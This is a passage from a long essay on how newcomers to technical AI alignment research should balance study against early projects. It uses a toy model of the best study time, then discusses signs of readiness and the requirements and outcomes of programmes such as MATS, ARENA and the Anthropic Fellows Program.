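multiplicative: R = H × A

Suppose long study would raise the programmer's H from 1 to 2. When A is 1, the sum A + H and the product A × H both rise by 1. When A has grown to 10, the sum rises from 11 to 12 and the product from 10 to 20.

On the additive model, a newcomer should start research soon, while her share of the work still matters, or work on getting safe and useful research out of later AI systems. Years of preparation would mostly be wasted. On the multiplicative model, the understanding she builds now becomes more valuable as the systems improve, and even a project with unremarkable results is worthwhile if it teaches her to judge the next one. The post also suggests choosing ambitious ideas that the next generation of AI is less likely to make obsolete.

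One commenter doubted that supervision of this kind would remain the bottleneck for long and thought scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people check systems more capable than themselves, was a better investment because everyone's research gains from it. Someone objected that nobody can say how much safety such methods provide without more basic science, which again requires people who understand the subject. Another commenter thought language models multiply a person's competence, so they worsen the results of people whose competence is negative. This commenter finds the models useful only for questions the commenter can almost answer already, because the models usually give several convincing wrong answers before the right one.

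The studies don't settle which model is right, because none of them compared how people with different amounts of knowledge supervise the same agents on research. Human ideas did not help Chen and colleagues' agents, which fits poorly with the multiplicative model, at least where good benchmarks exist. But people still had to choose those benchmarks, and without one an agent has nothing to optimise. Balepur and colleagues' results with students fit both models, because prior skill did not improve the first program that agent users produced but did help them understand it.

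The programmer's first month should be much the same under both models, because she can't direct experiments she doesn't understand. After that, if she believes the additive model, she should go straight through her sprints and study only what they require. If she believes the multiplicative model, she should keep several hours a week for statistics, experimental design and close reading of good papers, even when no current project needs them. The number of hours depends partly on how long she expects human judgement to remain the scarce part of the work.

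## Why preparation runs on, and how to decide when to stop

Every plan open to the programmer has her try some kind of research after at most about twenty weeks of study. Some newcomers study for years, and a few have described it afterwards, mostly because they regretted part of it. Their accounts are good evidence of how preparation grows, but not of how often this happens.

### Study with no end point

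New researchers often pursue proxy goals, which stand in for what they really want, according to *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into*. Akash and Larsen want to prevent AI from destroying humanity's future, and they see newcomers replace that aim with getting better at machine learning. They don't object to learning it, but they say many learners can't explain which problem they need it for, which parts that problem requires, how long to spend, or what evidence would tell them to stop.

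A learner without those answers can always justify another course, because almost any branch of mathematics or computing might help. One person who had a grant for six months of self-study advised others to choose their reading partly by what they were most curious about. Their recommendations included a book on homotopy type theory, a modern foundation for mathematics, and one that combines topology with category theory, because they had found it hard to get motivated for topology alone. Curiosity probably helps people finish textbooks, but it doesn't help them decide when to stop studying and start research.

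An open-ended plan also delays the first outside test. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes a case from AI policy rather than technical research. A software developer in Canada began learning statistics and calculus in their spare time after OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. In 2023 the developer chose a master's degree aimed at government work, and during it worked through a deep learning course to make sure they knew the technical basics. PhD students and officials praised the developer, typically with comments like "wow, you sound super-qualified". After graduating, the developer applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy and got no interviews. One application asked in which area of AI governance the applicant's work had had the most impact, and the developer had no good answer.

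There were few jobs to apply for, so better preparation might not have changed the result, and the developer warns readers not to base a decision on one case. Still, applying for a handful of jobs during the degree would have revealed both the shortage and the awkward question a year or more earlier, which praise from people who weren't hiring did not do.

### Trying to catch up

The most detailed account of long study comes from an alignment researcher who finished a PhD in 2022. Early in 2018 he became convinced that somebody had to solve the alignment problem. He remembered little formal mathematics, so he started on the reading list of MIRI, an institute for theoretical alignment research. Over the next few years he worked through textbooks on set theory, linear algebra, statistics, real analysis (two volumes), reinforcement learning, logic, topology and functional analysis, and wrote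 up what he learned.

He now counts "catching up" with other thinkers among his mistakes. He admired three researchers for their knowledge of subjects such as thermodynamics and information theory, and felt obliged to reach their level. The list of prerequisites was also comforting because it always told him what to do next. In 2019 a colleague suggested that he put together an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem. He told himself it made more sense to read more papers first, which he later called a rationalisation, because nobody ever feels ready for that task. He went on proving theorems in an area he knew well, and thinks he should have left it much sooner.

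He is proud of the mathematics he studied, of leaving computational chemistry, and of two papers that a leading conference selected as spotlights. But he regrets his reason for studying and the questions he put off while he studied. His account is therefore weak evidence that the textbooks were a waste of time, and he can't know how he would have done without them.

One reader, a researcher who felt partly responsible for the catching up, admitted to studying science largely because it was exciting, and guessed that applied mathematics and computer science would have been more useful per hour. Another reader doubted that catching up was a mistake. This reader argued that a beginner who disagrees with an expert is usually wrong, and that trying to impress people who know more is a good way to learn what they know. That seems right for the first year or so, but a learner who follows this advice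 has no clear point at which to stop, because the experts keep learning too.

Deference can also send people back to the textbooks when they don't understand a passage. Akash and Larsen notice that newcomers who don't understand something assume they are stupid, when the writer may have explained it badly or been wrong. They suggest asking a respected colleague to explain it as if to an intelligent high-school student. The PhD researcher read in a psychology textbook that dogs are born with a reflex to salivate whenever they see food. He found this hard to believe, and in about eight minutes of searching he found a lecture in which Pavlov described puppies, raised on milk, that produced no saliva when they were first shown bread or meat. A commenter replied that the puppies may not have recognised bread as food, so the textbook could still be partly right. Even so, the search taught him more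 than deciding he needed a psychology course would have.

### Prerequisites that can wait

Nanda and Smith wrote a guide to the prerequisites for mechanistic interpretability because they thought newcomers "wildly overestimate" the skills it requires. In linear algebra, they ask for a deep, intuitive grasp of what a basis is, how to change from one to another, and why a matrix is a map between spaces. They also ask for probability from expected values to the central limit theorem, and for gradients and the chain rule from calculus. In programming, they want basic Python, about a third of a set of 100 exercises in NumPy (a library for arithmetic on arrays), and a linear regression in PyTorch, the usual library for neural networks. The learner then codes and trains a tiny GPT-2, which they describe as hard. They think Hilton's curriculum is probably a good use of time but much more than a newcomer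 strictly needs.

This is the judgement of two people who want to attract others to their field, and they give no data. But it matches the experience of Jay Bailey, who had about three and a half years as a software engineer and almost no machine learning when he received a grant in 2022. In *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant* he recalls believing that he needed a full linear algebra course before he touched PyTorch, which was "very far from true". He found this out early by showing his plan to an organisation that supports newcomers and to people at laboratories where he hoped to work. With their help he dropped many prerequisites and learned the mathematics alongside the machine learning. Linear algebra did prove useful when he reached transformers, so his mistake was mainly trying to learn it first.

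Bailey had planned 25 hours a week and managed about 20, or roughly 430 hours over the five months. He reproduced several reinforcement learning algorithms and built a transformer. He had left part of his plan open, and when he saw the field moving towards language models, he switched to them from reinforcement learning. At the end he won a place in MATS, which he thinks he probably wouldn't have got without the switch.

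A year later he was more critical. His goal had been to get into MATS, which was another proxy goal, and he thought it should have been to do good research in a particular subfield. At MATS he spent time on his mathematics although his strength was engineering. Afterwards he moved into interpretability and read a rigorous linear algebra textbook, which gave him a good understanding of what a basis is but took far longer than he needed. Then he entered a two-week research sprint, fell behind his partner, and gave up after a few days alone. He concluded that he wasn't suited to interpretability research, but he had already accepted six months of funding for it. He did engineering tasks for a stronger researcher instead, and the British government's AI safety body eventually hired him to work on evaluations of AI systems. MATS's profile page *Jay Bailey* now lists him at Arcadia Impact.

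Unnecessary prerequisites drive some people away before they try work they might have been good at. In 2023 a graduate earned an A in a university course on the mathematics of machine learning, but found it so hard that they decided theoretical alignment was a bad fit. They stopped studying machine learning that November and didn't try an empirical curriculum until the following May. A classmate who had worked as a language software developer found the mathematics too difficult and dropped out. The graduate worried that people like this classmate would decide they had no place in alignment, although much empirical work doesn't use what the course teaches.

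Bailey has a plausible explanation for the overestimate. Newcomers mostly see the field's most impressive papers, because those are the ones people share, and mistake these for average work. Reading several guides probably makes the overestimate worse. Each guide leaves out most subjects, but a nervous reader can combine the lists and end up with more to study than any single adviser would recommend.

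### Reading instead of running code

In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), Neel Nanda, co-author of that short list, sets the one-month limit on basics and warns against reading for months without writing any code. A reader can go on like this for a long time because reading doesn't expose her mistakes the way failing code does. She may misunderstand activation patching for months before she finds out.

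Nanda's remedy in *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* is to combine reading with research. To understand a paper properly, a reader should play with the model it studied and test its basic claims, which takes minutes for simple experiments on small models. If the programmer reads this way, she doesn't need to decide when to stop reading and start research.

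Choosing what to work on can also use up months. A recent graduate asked Nanda whether to spend hours, days or weeks picking a research area before learning its basics. He replied that trying some of the basics is one of the best ways to choose, and that newcomers often get so absorbed in finding the optimal thing to do that they forget to do anything. The graduate recognised the habit, saying that every article seemed to recommend something else, so there was always another link to follow.

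*My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* describes preparation that took longer than planned for several reasons. A senior software developer allowed six months, from the start of 2022, to become a research engineer at an AI laboratory. That summer the developer emigrated because of the war between Russia and Ukraine, and also found reading papers in English slow. But the developer also blames spending too much time on a reading curriculum and notes, when engineering was clearly a better fit.

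The developer then made the opposite mistake by spending 453 hours over 10 to 12 months on one risky project. It led to a paper at a conference workshop, but the developer thinks the team should have published what it had when the training programme ended. About three weeks of work on an evaluation for the UK's AI Security Institute was a better use of time. So a project with no end date can run on too long, just as a course of study can. The closing advice is to split time between theory and practice 60/40 rather than 90/10, and to keep early projects to one or two months. Even at 60 per cent, theory would take over 600 of the programmer's thousand or so hours, about three times what Nanda's month allows.

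### Eighteen weeks of textbooks

Studying the textbooks first can work. Nate Soares decided to contribute to MIRI's mathematics in 2013, while he was a programmer at Google. *The mechanics of my recent productivity* describes how he studied for just under 500 hours from 11 August to 12 December, mostly in the mornings, evenings and weekends around his job. He read all of five textbooks and half of two more, on subjects such as set theory, computability and model theory (the study of which structures satisfy a set of axioms). In December MIRI invited him to a workshop for two days, with the option to stay longer if things went well. He stayed and helped discover a result in mathematical logic. MIRI made him a research associate, then a full-time researcher about a month later, and its executive director fourteen months after that.

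His case differs from the open-ended ones. He had taken real analysis at university and had a degree in computer science, so he started well ahead of a beginner. He studied what one group used, apart from two early psychology books that he later thought were not very relevant. He wrote reviews of most of the books, which exposed gaps in his understanding. At the workshop, researchers who knew the subject could tell within two days whether he understood it. The pace was hard on him. He lost a little weight and twice caught himself grinding his teeth in his sleep.

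The work was theoretical, so he could have learned little from small experiments. The trade-off is different for the programmer, because she would learn something from experiments while she studied less.

### A simple model of when to stop

That trade-off is easier to see in a small calculation. It is an illustration made up for the purpose, and the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a newcomer's knowledge k is the number of months she has studied, and that her research output per month is

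output per month = 1 − e^(−k/3)

where 1 is the most she could ever produce. After one month of study she works at 28 per cent of that rate, after three months at 63 per cent, and after six at 86 per cent, so each additional month helps less. She has T months altogether. If research teaches her nothing, her total output is

total = (T − k) × (1 − e^(−k/3))

Another month of study makes every remaining month more productive but leaves one fewer. Total output is highest when the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at 3.9 months of study for T = 12 and 7.1 months for T = 36.

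Now suppose that research also teaches her, half as fast as study does. After t months of research her knowledge is k + t/2, and adding up her output over the T − k months of research gives

total = (T − k) − 6e^(−k/3) × (1 − e^(−(T−k)/6))

The table gives the best study time in months for three lengths of time and three speeds of learning. The best study time falls to 1.8 months for T = 12 and 2.1 months for T = 36.

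| Months available | Research teaches nothing | Research teaches a quarter as fast as study | Research teaches half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 36 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 2.1 |

Extending a newcomer's deadline from 12 months to 36 adds more than three months of study if she learns nothing from research, but only about nine days if she learns half as fast from research as from study. If she learned equally fast from both, she should start research at once, whatever her deadline. In this model, how much she learns from research matters more than the deadline.

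The speed at which people learn from research probably differs a lot. Someone with a weekly mentor, or whose experiments have known answers, finds her mistakes and learns from them. Someone who works alone on a steering vector with padding tokens in the average may learn almost nothing, or learn something false. Wrong guesses about this speed are also not equally harmful. Over 12 months, a newcomer who studies for 3.9 months loses about 8 per cent of her possible output if research would have taught her at half speed. If she studies for only 1.8 months and research teaches her nothing, she loses about 22 per cent. But if she studies for six months when research would have taught her, she loses 27 per cent.

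The model leaves out forgetting, which would favour shorter study. It also assumes that a beginner's poor results are merely worth less, when a wrong result can mislead other people. The best study time depends on how long knowledge takes to build up, which may be much longer in theoretical work. With 12 in place of 3 in the formula for output, the best study time over 36 months is 12.9 months if people learn nothing from doing research and 6.4 months if they learn half as fast as they do from studying.

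### The argument from short forecasts

Some people say newcomers have no time to study because powerful AI is coming soon. One commenter on *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* reasoned that if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, were two or three years away, two years of background study would use up most of the time left. The commenter thought it might be better to work directly on alignment even with five to ten years left. Forecasts vary widely. In July 2026, the forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting site, were August 2028 for a weak form of general AI and October 2032 for a fuller one. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) expected 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

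In the model, studying for two years out of three is a bad plan even if research teaches nothing, giving a total of about 12 against 26 for the best plan. Two years of study is nearly as hard to defend with more time. Someone with ten years should still study for only about 11 months if research teaches nothing, and about two months if it teaches half as fast as study does. So the commenter is right about the two years, but the reason has little to do with forecasts, at least in work where knowledge builds up quickly.

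Forecasts do matter for the slow kind of learning. With 12 in the formula, and assuming research teaches nothing, the best study time is about 13 months if three years remain and about 26 if ten do. So someone who expects powerful AI by 2029 has a much stronger reason to avoid a long theoretical education than to shorten a two-month course in deep learning.

Planning around the shortest forecast also has a drawback. The post appeared in September 2022. Someone who began two years of study that month would have finished in September 2024 and had two more years since then to use what they learned. A newcomer who rejected any long preparation because they assumed they had only two or three years would probably now wish they had done some of it. The same may or may not happen to people who choose today. The programmer can't settle that question by reading more forecasts, and the answer barely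 changes her plan.

### The case for a long, wide education

Guy Raveh, commenting on the same post, doubted its advice that newcomers skip degrees and proxy goals. He thought useful innovations, particularly in new fields, had come from people with a wide and deep education that takes years to acquire, and from fragmented research by people who were not necessarily thinking about a distant final goal. He asked whether the advice would build a productive field or only produce people vaguely similar to researchers already considered successful, who might engage well with existing work but struggle to step outside it.

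He gives no cases, and the claim is hard to test because people remember widely educated innovators and forget those who discovered nothing. It is still somewhat plausible, because nobody has solved alignment, so there is no proven approach to teach, and a field whose members all learned the same four techniques might well share the same blind spots.

The argument is a better case for spending years learning than for putting off research until the learning is done. Most of a PhD is research. Schulman learned trajectory optimisation because of his knot-tying robot, and the researcher with the long list of textbooks was writing papers while he read. Someone who knows both him and Soares estimates that their skill took perhaps a year or two of full-time effort, spread over three to five years, including practice in noticing their own mistakes as well as technical study. That is comparable to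 the work of a degree, but neither of them finished it before he began to contribute.

A field can also gain breadth by recruiting people who already have it. In a favorable comment on *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into*, Geoffrey Miller wrote that many alignment experts seem to assume all newcomers are in their early twenties, whereas some have had successful careers in other disciplines. These newcomers bring perspectives that the field may lack, and are less likely to accept other people's assumptions. But they can make a different mistake, as Miller admits he has, by believing that alignment would progress five times faster if only everyone understood the newcomer's discipline.

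This leaves some room for Raveh's view. A student with several years to prepare, no fixed problem and an interest in theory has good reasons to study widely, and the field probably gains if some people do. The programmer has only six months, but if she wants breadth, she can get it with less delay to her research by studying a few hours a week alongside it for the next five years.

### Rules for stopping

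A time limit is the simplest rule, because the programmer can follow it without judging whether she is ready. In the model, the exact date makes little difference. With 12 months available and research that teaches half as fast as study, stopping anywhere between one and three months gives a total within about 3 per cent of the best. The limit should depend on her starting point, since one month assumes that she already knows some machine learning. The weakness of a time limit is that people extend it, which will be harder if she has arranged something for that date, such as a first meeting with a collaborator.

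Backchaining ends study by giving it a finite list. Suppose she picks the experiment on refusal and wants to remove the refusal direction from a model. If u is that direction, as a vector of length 1, she changes each activation h to

h′ = h − (h · u) × u

To understand this, she needs to know that h · u measures how far h points along u. With u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0), h · u is 3. Subtracting 3u from h gives h′ = (5 − 1.8, 0 − 2.4) = (3.2, −2.4), and h′ · u is 0. Learning this takes an afternoon. She also has to learn to record activations, average them, and change them while the model generates text. She doesn't need the Hessian, reinforcement learning or topology for this, so she can leave them for later.

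Each item on the list has prerequisites of its own, and those have others, so she may end up back at the textbooks. She can limit this by going down one level, and further only when she can't follow an explanation. Showing the list to someone who does the work also helps, as it helped Bailey. She also shouldn't demand a complete account of how her first experiment leads to a safe future. Akash and Larsen want newcomers to keep the final goal in mind, but they also warn that insisting on such an account can lead to doing nothing.

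Choosing evidence in advance answers their complaint about proxy goals most directly. Before she starts a topic, the programmer writes down what will end it. "Understand transformers" is too open-ended, because she can always understand them better, and finishing a book shows only that she got through it. She could instead write "My GPT-2 gives the same outputs as the published one" or "I can patch activations in a small model with only the documentation open". She should also write down what she will do if she fails by a certain date, such as asking for help or choosing an easier problem, since otherwise failure becomes a reason for more reading.

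An early project can serve as a test even before the month of basics is over. Many applicants to Nanda's mentoring programme who are new to interpretability spend a weekend on a small project, and he expects this to teach them much more about whether they want to do the work than a lot of reading and thinking would. Bailey found this out from his sprint, but only after he had accepted six months of funding. A project also gives a rough estimate of the number that mattered most in the model. After the weekend, the programmer can list what she learned and compare it with what she learned in her last two days of study. If the list is long, she can start research sooner than she planned. If it is short because she couldn't tell what had gone wrong, starting at once would risk the unnoticed errors that beginners make when working alone, and she should first find someone to check her work or pick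 a project with a known answer. More textbooks would help only if the list shows a particular thing she didn't understand.

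## Signs that someone is ready to contribute

A weekend project can show a programmer what to study next. A mentor or employer wants to know how far they can rely on her work, which depends partly on how much of it they will check.

### Ready for what

In a supervised project, a newcomer has to run experiments, report the results honestly and learn quickly, but with a mentor she can manage despite having little research taste and large gaps in theory. Without a mentor, she also has to choose the question, catch errors that produce plausible numbers, and decide when to stop. In an engineering job at a large lab, other people make most of those choices, but the job requires much stronger engineering skills.

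People don't always become ready for different kinds of alignment work in the same order. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (Rogers-Smith, 2022) advises strong software engineers to consider applying immediately for jobs on alignment teams that require no machine learning, such as building tools for networks too large for one GPU. It quotes a view from Anthropic that long coding experience is the hard part and that the company can teach the machine learning. So a software engineer with ten years' experience might be ready for a job at a lab but not ready to run a two-week study alone. Coding agents may have taken over some of this engineering work since 2022.

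Theorists have no small model to practise on, so they need another test. Rogers-Smith thinks it is a good sign if someone could get into a top PhD programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science, had they spent their first degree preparing for it. This measures general ability more than readiness, and few people can accurately judge whether they would get in. There are better signs for empirical work, listed below from weakest to strongest.

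### Explaining and coding the core techniques

The weakest sign is that someone can use the core techniques of mechanistic interpretability on a small model and explain them, which is the standard for finishing the field's month of basics. A learner who meets it can work with the usual tools and follow many of the field's papers.

A newcomer can test her understanding better if she predicts a result before running the experiment. For example, she might run a model on two prompts of the same length, A and B, and copy the whole residual stream, at every token position, from the run on A into the run on B at one layer. Everything after that layer depends only on those values, so the output for B should now match the output for A. Someone who can predict this and uses it to check her patching code understands activation patching better than someone who can only describe it.

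This sign is weak because an assistant can write both the code and the explanation. A learner's confidence is not much better evidence. ARENA, a five-week bootcamp in London that teaches the foundations for technical safety work, surveyed its 26 participants in mid-2026. Their average confidence that they could build a one-layer transformer from scratch rose from 6.6 to 9.2 out of 10, and 16 of them gave themselves the full 10. But they rated their competence in interpretability at only 6.3, and some reported that they or others had got through about half of that week's material. Even if these ratings are accurate, a 10 for building a toy transformer is weak evidence that someone can use one to answer a question.

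### Reproducing a published result

Schulman's test is whether someone can easily reproduce the best published results. This is harder than completing a tutorial because papers leave out details. The programmer can't afford to reproduce the best results on language models, but she can test herself on results from small ones, such as the refusal experiment.

DeepMind offered a more modest version to engineers. According to Rogers-Smith, DeepMind was probably interested in interviewing people who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. Three hundred hours would take the programmer seven and a half weeks, more than a quarter of her leave. The number of hours is a weaker sign of skill now that agents can do much of the engineering, so an interviewer would probably learn more by asking her why she made each choice.

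A matching score can also come from luck. Suppose the published score is 80, but a bug lowers her average to 77, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. If she counts 79 or above as a match, one run has a 16 per cent chance of matching. With five runs, the chance of at least one match is 58 per cent, and once she gets one she'll stop looking for the bug. She can guard against this by choosing the number of runs in advance and reporting all of them.

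A candidate who fails to reproduce a paper's result isn't always at fault, because the paper may have left out a detail. If she finds that detail and shows that the result depends on it, she has given better evidence of readiness than someone who matches the score at once with downloaded code. Even an excellent reproduction doesn't show that she can choose a research question, since somebody else chose this one.

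### Trying to refute one's own finding

A finished small project is a stronger sign if the newcomer has seriously tried to prove herself wrong. For example, the programmer trains a linear probe to separate true statements about cities from false ones, using GPT-2 Small's 768 activations at the last token of each statement. The probe classifies all 200 training statements correctly. The perfect score isn't evidence that the probe works, because a linear classifier with more weights than training examples can almost always fit any labels, even random ones.

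The probe scores 91 per cent on 100 new statements. She then trains a second classifier that uses only which words occur in each statement, and it scores 88 per cent. The standard error of a score near 90 per cent on 100 statements is about 3 points, so the model's internal values may add no information beyond the words. When she tests the probe on true and false statements about arithmetic, it scores 54 per cent, close to guessing. She concludes that it mostly learned something about the wording of her city statements.

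A mentor should be more impressed by that conclusion than by the 91 per cent. A well-analysed negative result is worth more than a poorly supported positive one, but newcomers often grasp at positive results because they think nothing else is worth sharing. The programmer has also shown that she can run a project without instructions.

Candidates can also test a claim with checks that could never have failed, such as rerunning the same probe on the same data. An interviewer can find this out by asking which result would have made the candidate give up the claim. Someone who tried to refute it can usually answer at once. One project is a small sample, and if a mentor suggested the question and the controls, it mostly shows that the candidate can carry out a good plan.

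### A public write-up that others can check

The strongest of these signs is a public write-up with one to three clear claims, the evidence for each, and code that strangers can run. A reader who doubts the 88 per cent result can then rerun the word classifier. Writing also helps the newcomer, because people often discover only when they write up a project that they forgot an experiment or don't yet know what the project was about.

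A newcomer can publish her work in several forms. A blog post is fine to begin with. A preprint takes little more effort than a careful post and looks more like a credential, though first-time submitters need an endorsement from someone who has already written several. Workshops at the big conferences have a much lower bar than the conferences themselves, and newcomers tend to overestimate the bar for both preprints and workshops. Doctoral applicants need more. In 2022 Rogers-Smith thought that a decent chance at a top-20 machine learning programme took, very roughly, one first-author workshop paper and one paper at a leading conference as about third author.

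Conference acceptance is a noisy sign too. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same submissions, each would have rejected about half of the papers the other chose as spotlights. A famous co-author is no guarantee either, because senior researchers sometimes put their names on papers that turn out to be substantially false. Agents can now produce papers that look complete, as Kirgis and colleagues showed with two that the original researchers rejected. So readers learn more from checking one claim in a paper than from knowing that the paper exists.

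Rewarding whatever is easy to show also has a downside, because people whose careers depend on visible output have a reason to pick projects that will finish within three months. One alignment researcher spent a 2017 internship mostly sitting and thinking about AI safety and produced only a few blog posts, but he believes it nudged him towards thinking more deeply afterwards. A theorist's best early work may have just as little visible output, and this list of signs would miss it.

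### Why employers want evidence that is hard to fake

A hiring manager has to judge each applicant after a few hours of contact, and every applicant tries to look like a perfect fit. Evidence helps only if a weak candidate would find it much harder to produce than a strong one. Most people who pay attention can finish an online course, so a certificate doesn't distinguish strong candidates from weak ones. A strong candidate might take four weeks to complete a public project with sound experimental controls, while a weak candidate might never finish one.

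In many places, and especially in the United States, referees exaggerate so much that managers mostly ignore references from people they don't know. Productivity and conscientiousness matter a great deal but are hard to judge in an interview. A mentor who has met someone every week for three months can judge both, so mentoring programmes are useful for introductions as well as training. If a candidate's public record is good enough, the interviews may serve only to confirm that she can write code and run experiments, and to check for any obvious problem.

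Evidence that persuades employers also persuades mentors. The programmer can look for a mentor through a programme or by writing directly to researchers, and either way a finished public project shows that she works without being pushed. She should be a little choosy about mentors, since many are not great researchers, or have good taste in another field and poor taste in alignment. Once she has a mentor, she can repeat each piece of advice in her own words and ask what she got wrong. Collaborators are much easier to find than mentors.

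AI assistants have made polished writing easy to produce, and programmes have reacted. MATS's *Autumn 2026* page bars applicants from using language models to write any part of an application unless a particular task allows it, and those who do may lose their place in the process. Live conversation is harder to fake, and the Anthropic Fellows Program ends its selection with research interviews and research discussions, according to Opportunities for Youth's *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026* (2026), a listing by an outside site.

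### What programmes ask for

Programmes accept weaker evidence of readiness than employers do because programmes provide supervision. Most ask for strong Python and good reasoning, but little machine learning.

| Programme | Length | Entry requirements | Selection tasks | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, eighth round (2026) | 5 weeks, full-time | Python above all; likely to work on safety | Coding test, interview | 27 started, from 571 applicants |
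| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks, full-time; extension of 6 to 12 months | Reasoning and research potential; machine learning experience optional | Written answers, reasoning test, assessments of coding and research taste, references, mentors' own tasks | About 4 to 7 per cent of applicants |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months, full-time | Strong Python; no PhD, papers or machine learning experience | References, technical assessments, research interviews and discussions | 10 to 15 planned for the pilot |
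| Saturday course on ARENA's material | About 14 weeks, part-time | Not stated | Written application only | 21 of 46 applicants |

ARENA describes itself as not truly entry-level, though its subject matter suggests a beginners' course. Twelve of the 26 people who finished in June 2026 held or were working towards doctorates, and eight came from AI safety work or fellowships. Yet on arrival the group rated their PyTorch skills at an average of only 4.3 out of 10. ARENA wanted people with strong general ability who lacked skills it could teach.

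For the round that starts in January 2027, MATS gave all applicants a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning, which it says requires no special preparation. Applicants for empirical work who advanced took one or two assessments of research taste and technical skill. The coding assessment lasts three to five hours. Mentors then reviewed the applications to their own projects, often with interviews and further tasks. In its announcement of the round, MATS welcomes technical researchers without machine learning experience if they can show strong reasoning and research potential. But it advises applicants to build visible evidence of their skills, and it describes the strongest candidates as having a record of research or other relevant competence. Someone with no record may therefore be eligible but have a poor chance.

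The Anthropic Fellows Program has similarly open requirements. For the fellowship starting in January 2027, USC Viterbi's *Apply Today* (2026), a notice from a university careers service, lists strong Python as the main technical requirement, along with an interest in Anthropic's mission. Fellows work on an empirical project and aim to produce something public, such as a paper. Anthropic has also required fellows to be in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada with the right to work there, and it couldn't sponsor visas.

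Part-time courses are easier to enter. *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* reports that one such course chose 21 people from 46 applications without interviews, and asked each for a deposit of 150 Australian dollars to discourage dropping out. The group met on Saturdays from 9.30 to 5, covered the core of ARENA's material, and spent the last three weeks on research projects. Covering all of ARENA's material at that pace would have taken 25 weeks.

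For the programmer, the dates matter more than the requirements. MATS closed applications for its winter round 19 weeks before the start, and ARENA closed its applications 11 weeks before. If she wants a programme to begin as her 26 weeks of leave end, she has to apply to MATS by about week 7 and to ARENA by about week 15. She won't have started her first mini-project by week 7, but she should still apply to MATS, because the first form takes a few hours, and MATS says that earlier applications don't count against anyone and that it routinely accepts people who have applied many times. One applicant's account, *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, compares the second stage to applying for college, with tests, references and essays all due within about a week, so she should keep that week free.

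### What became of the participants

Six of ARENA's 26 participants finished the course with full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months. All six had confirmed these jobs before the course began, so the course can't have led to them. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which ARENA credits to the participants' time on the course. Eight more were applying for jobs.

Participants' average self-rated competence also rose during the course, from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluating language models. These ratings come from surveys rather than tests, and they are hard to compare even between two groups on the same course. The 2026 summer group was ARENA's most academically senior so far and came from its largest pool of applicants, yet it rated itself lower on arrival than the previous group. ARENA suspects that doctoral students from other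 fields were especially aware of what they didn't know.

Participants estimated that learning the material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks, compared with four on the course. They estimated 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning but only 1.3 for evaluations. Nobody can check these guesses, but they suggest which parts the programmer could most easily learn by herself. One participant thought the course helped mainly by providing the structure and motivation to learn, rather than by saving time.

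MATS reports that 75 per cent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, and that its researchers have produced more than 215 publications in four years. In January 2026 it gave the proportion as about 80 per cent. An older survey shows how uncertain such figures can be. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 78 per cent of respondents were working on alignment, but only 72 people, or 46 per cent of the alumni from the first four rounds, had answered. About 56 of the roughly 157 alumni were therefore known to be working on alignment, so the true figure could have been anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the others were, to 90 per cent, if all of them were. It was probably below 78 per cent, because people with good news are more likely to answer.

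Only 10 per cent of MATS alumni thought the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14 per cent thought it had done so by one to six months. Mentored research doesn't guarantee a good publication record, the strongest sign of readiness. At the end of the winter 2023–24 round, more than 60 per cent of MATS scholars still considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in alignment.

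According to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* page, over 80 per cent of fellows in one earlier cohort produced papers. Anthropic selected these fellows from a pool of applicants, paid them and gave them mentors, so the figure shows what selected applicants can do with plenty of support.

These figures don't show how much a programme added. A programme that accepts one applicant in twenty picks people who would often have done well anyway. If 75 per cent of them would have found alignment jobs without it, a programme that taught nothing could report the same figure. The figures also have no comparison group, and they come from the organisations that run the programmes, which need to impress funders. These organisations could do better by tracking the applicants they only just rejected, who should be very similar to the ones they only just accepted. Some rejected applicants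 would join other programmes, which would blur the comparison, but it would still be much better than none.

### Noise in the judgements

Acceptances and rejections are unreliable signs of readiness, as Lawrence Chan argues in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023). An application contains little information, and first-round reviewers for Berkeley's PhD programme in AI were expected to spend about ten minutes on each one. An applicant may happen to have practised the problem in a coding test, or may be interviewed at a bad time of day. Research taste is hard to assess in newcomers because almost everyone's first ideas are poor. Yet Chan had met people who gave up on AI safety after one or two rejections, and others who were too scared to apply for anything after one bad conversation with a well-known researcher.

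Places are also scarce, so a rejection is much weaker evidence than an acceptance about whether an applicant would do well. Suppose 570 people apply for 35 places, and 100 of them would do well. Before the decision, an applicant's chance of being one of the 100 is 17.5 per cent. Even if the programme picked perfectly, it would have to turn away 65 of the 100, so a rejected applicant's chance would still be 12 per cent. If only 20 of the 35 people it picked would do well, the chance would be 15 per cent for a rejected applicant and 57 per cent for an accepted one.

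Mentors also disagree about the same applicant. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes interviews with twelve mentors, of whom five made an offer and seven did not. That was an unusually good result, but someone with the same abilities who had met only two or three of those mentors could easily have received no offers.

An unsigned analysis of MATS's selection data (2026) points the same way, though it deserves some caution because it is not on MATS's own website and its status is unclear. In three rounds, applicants' scores on a coding test helped to predict who got in, but had almost no relation to the ratings that mentors later gave to those admitted. According to a companion page, *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, all the application data together explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings in three rounds of 55 to 67 people.

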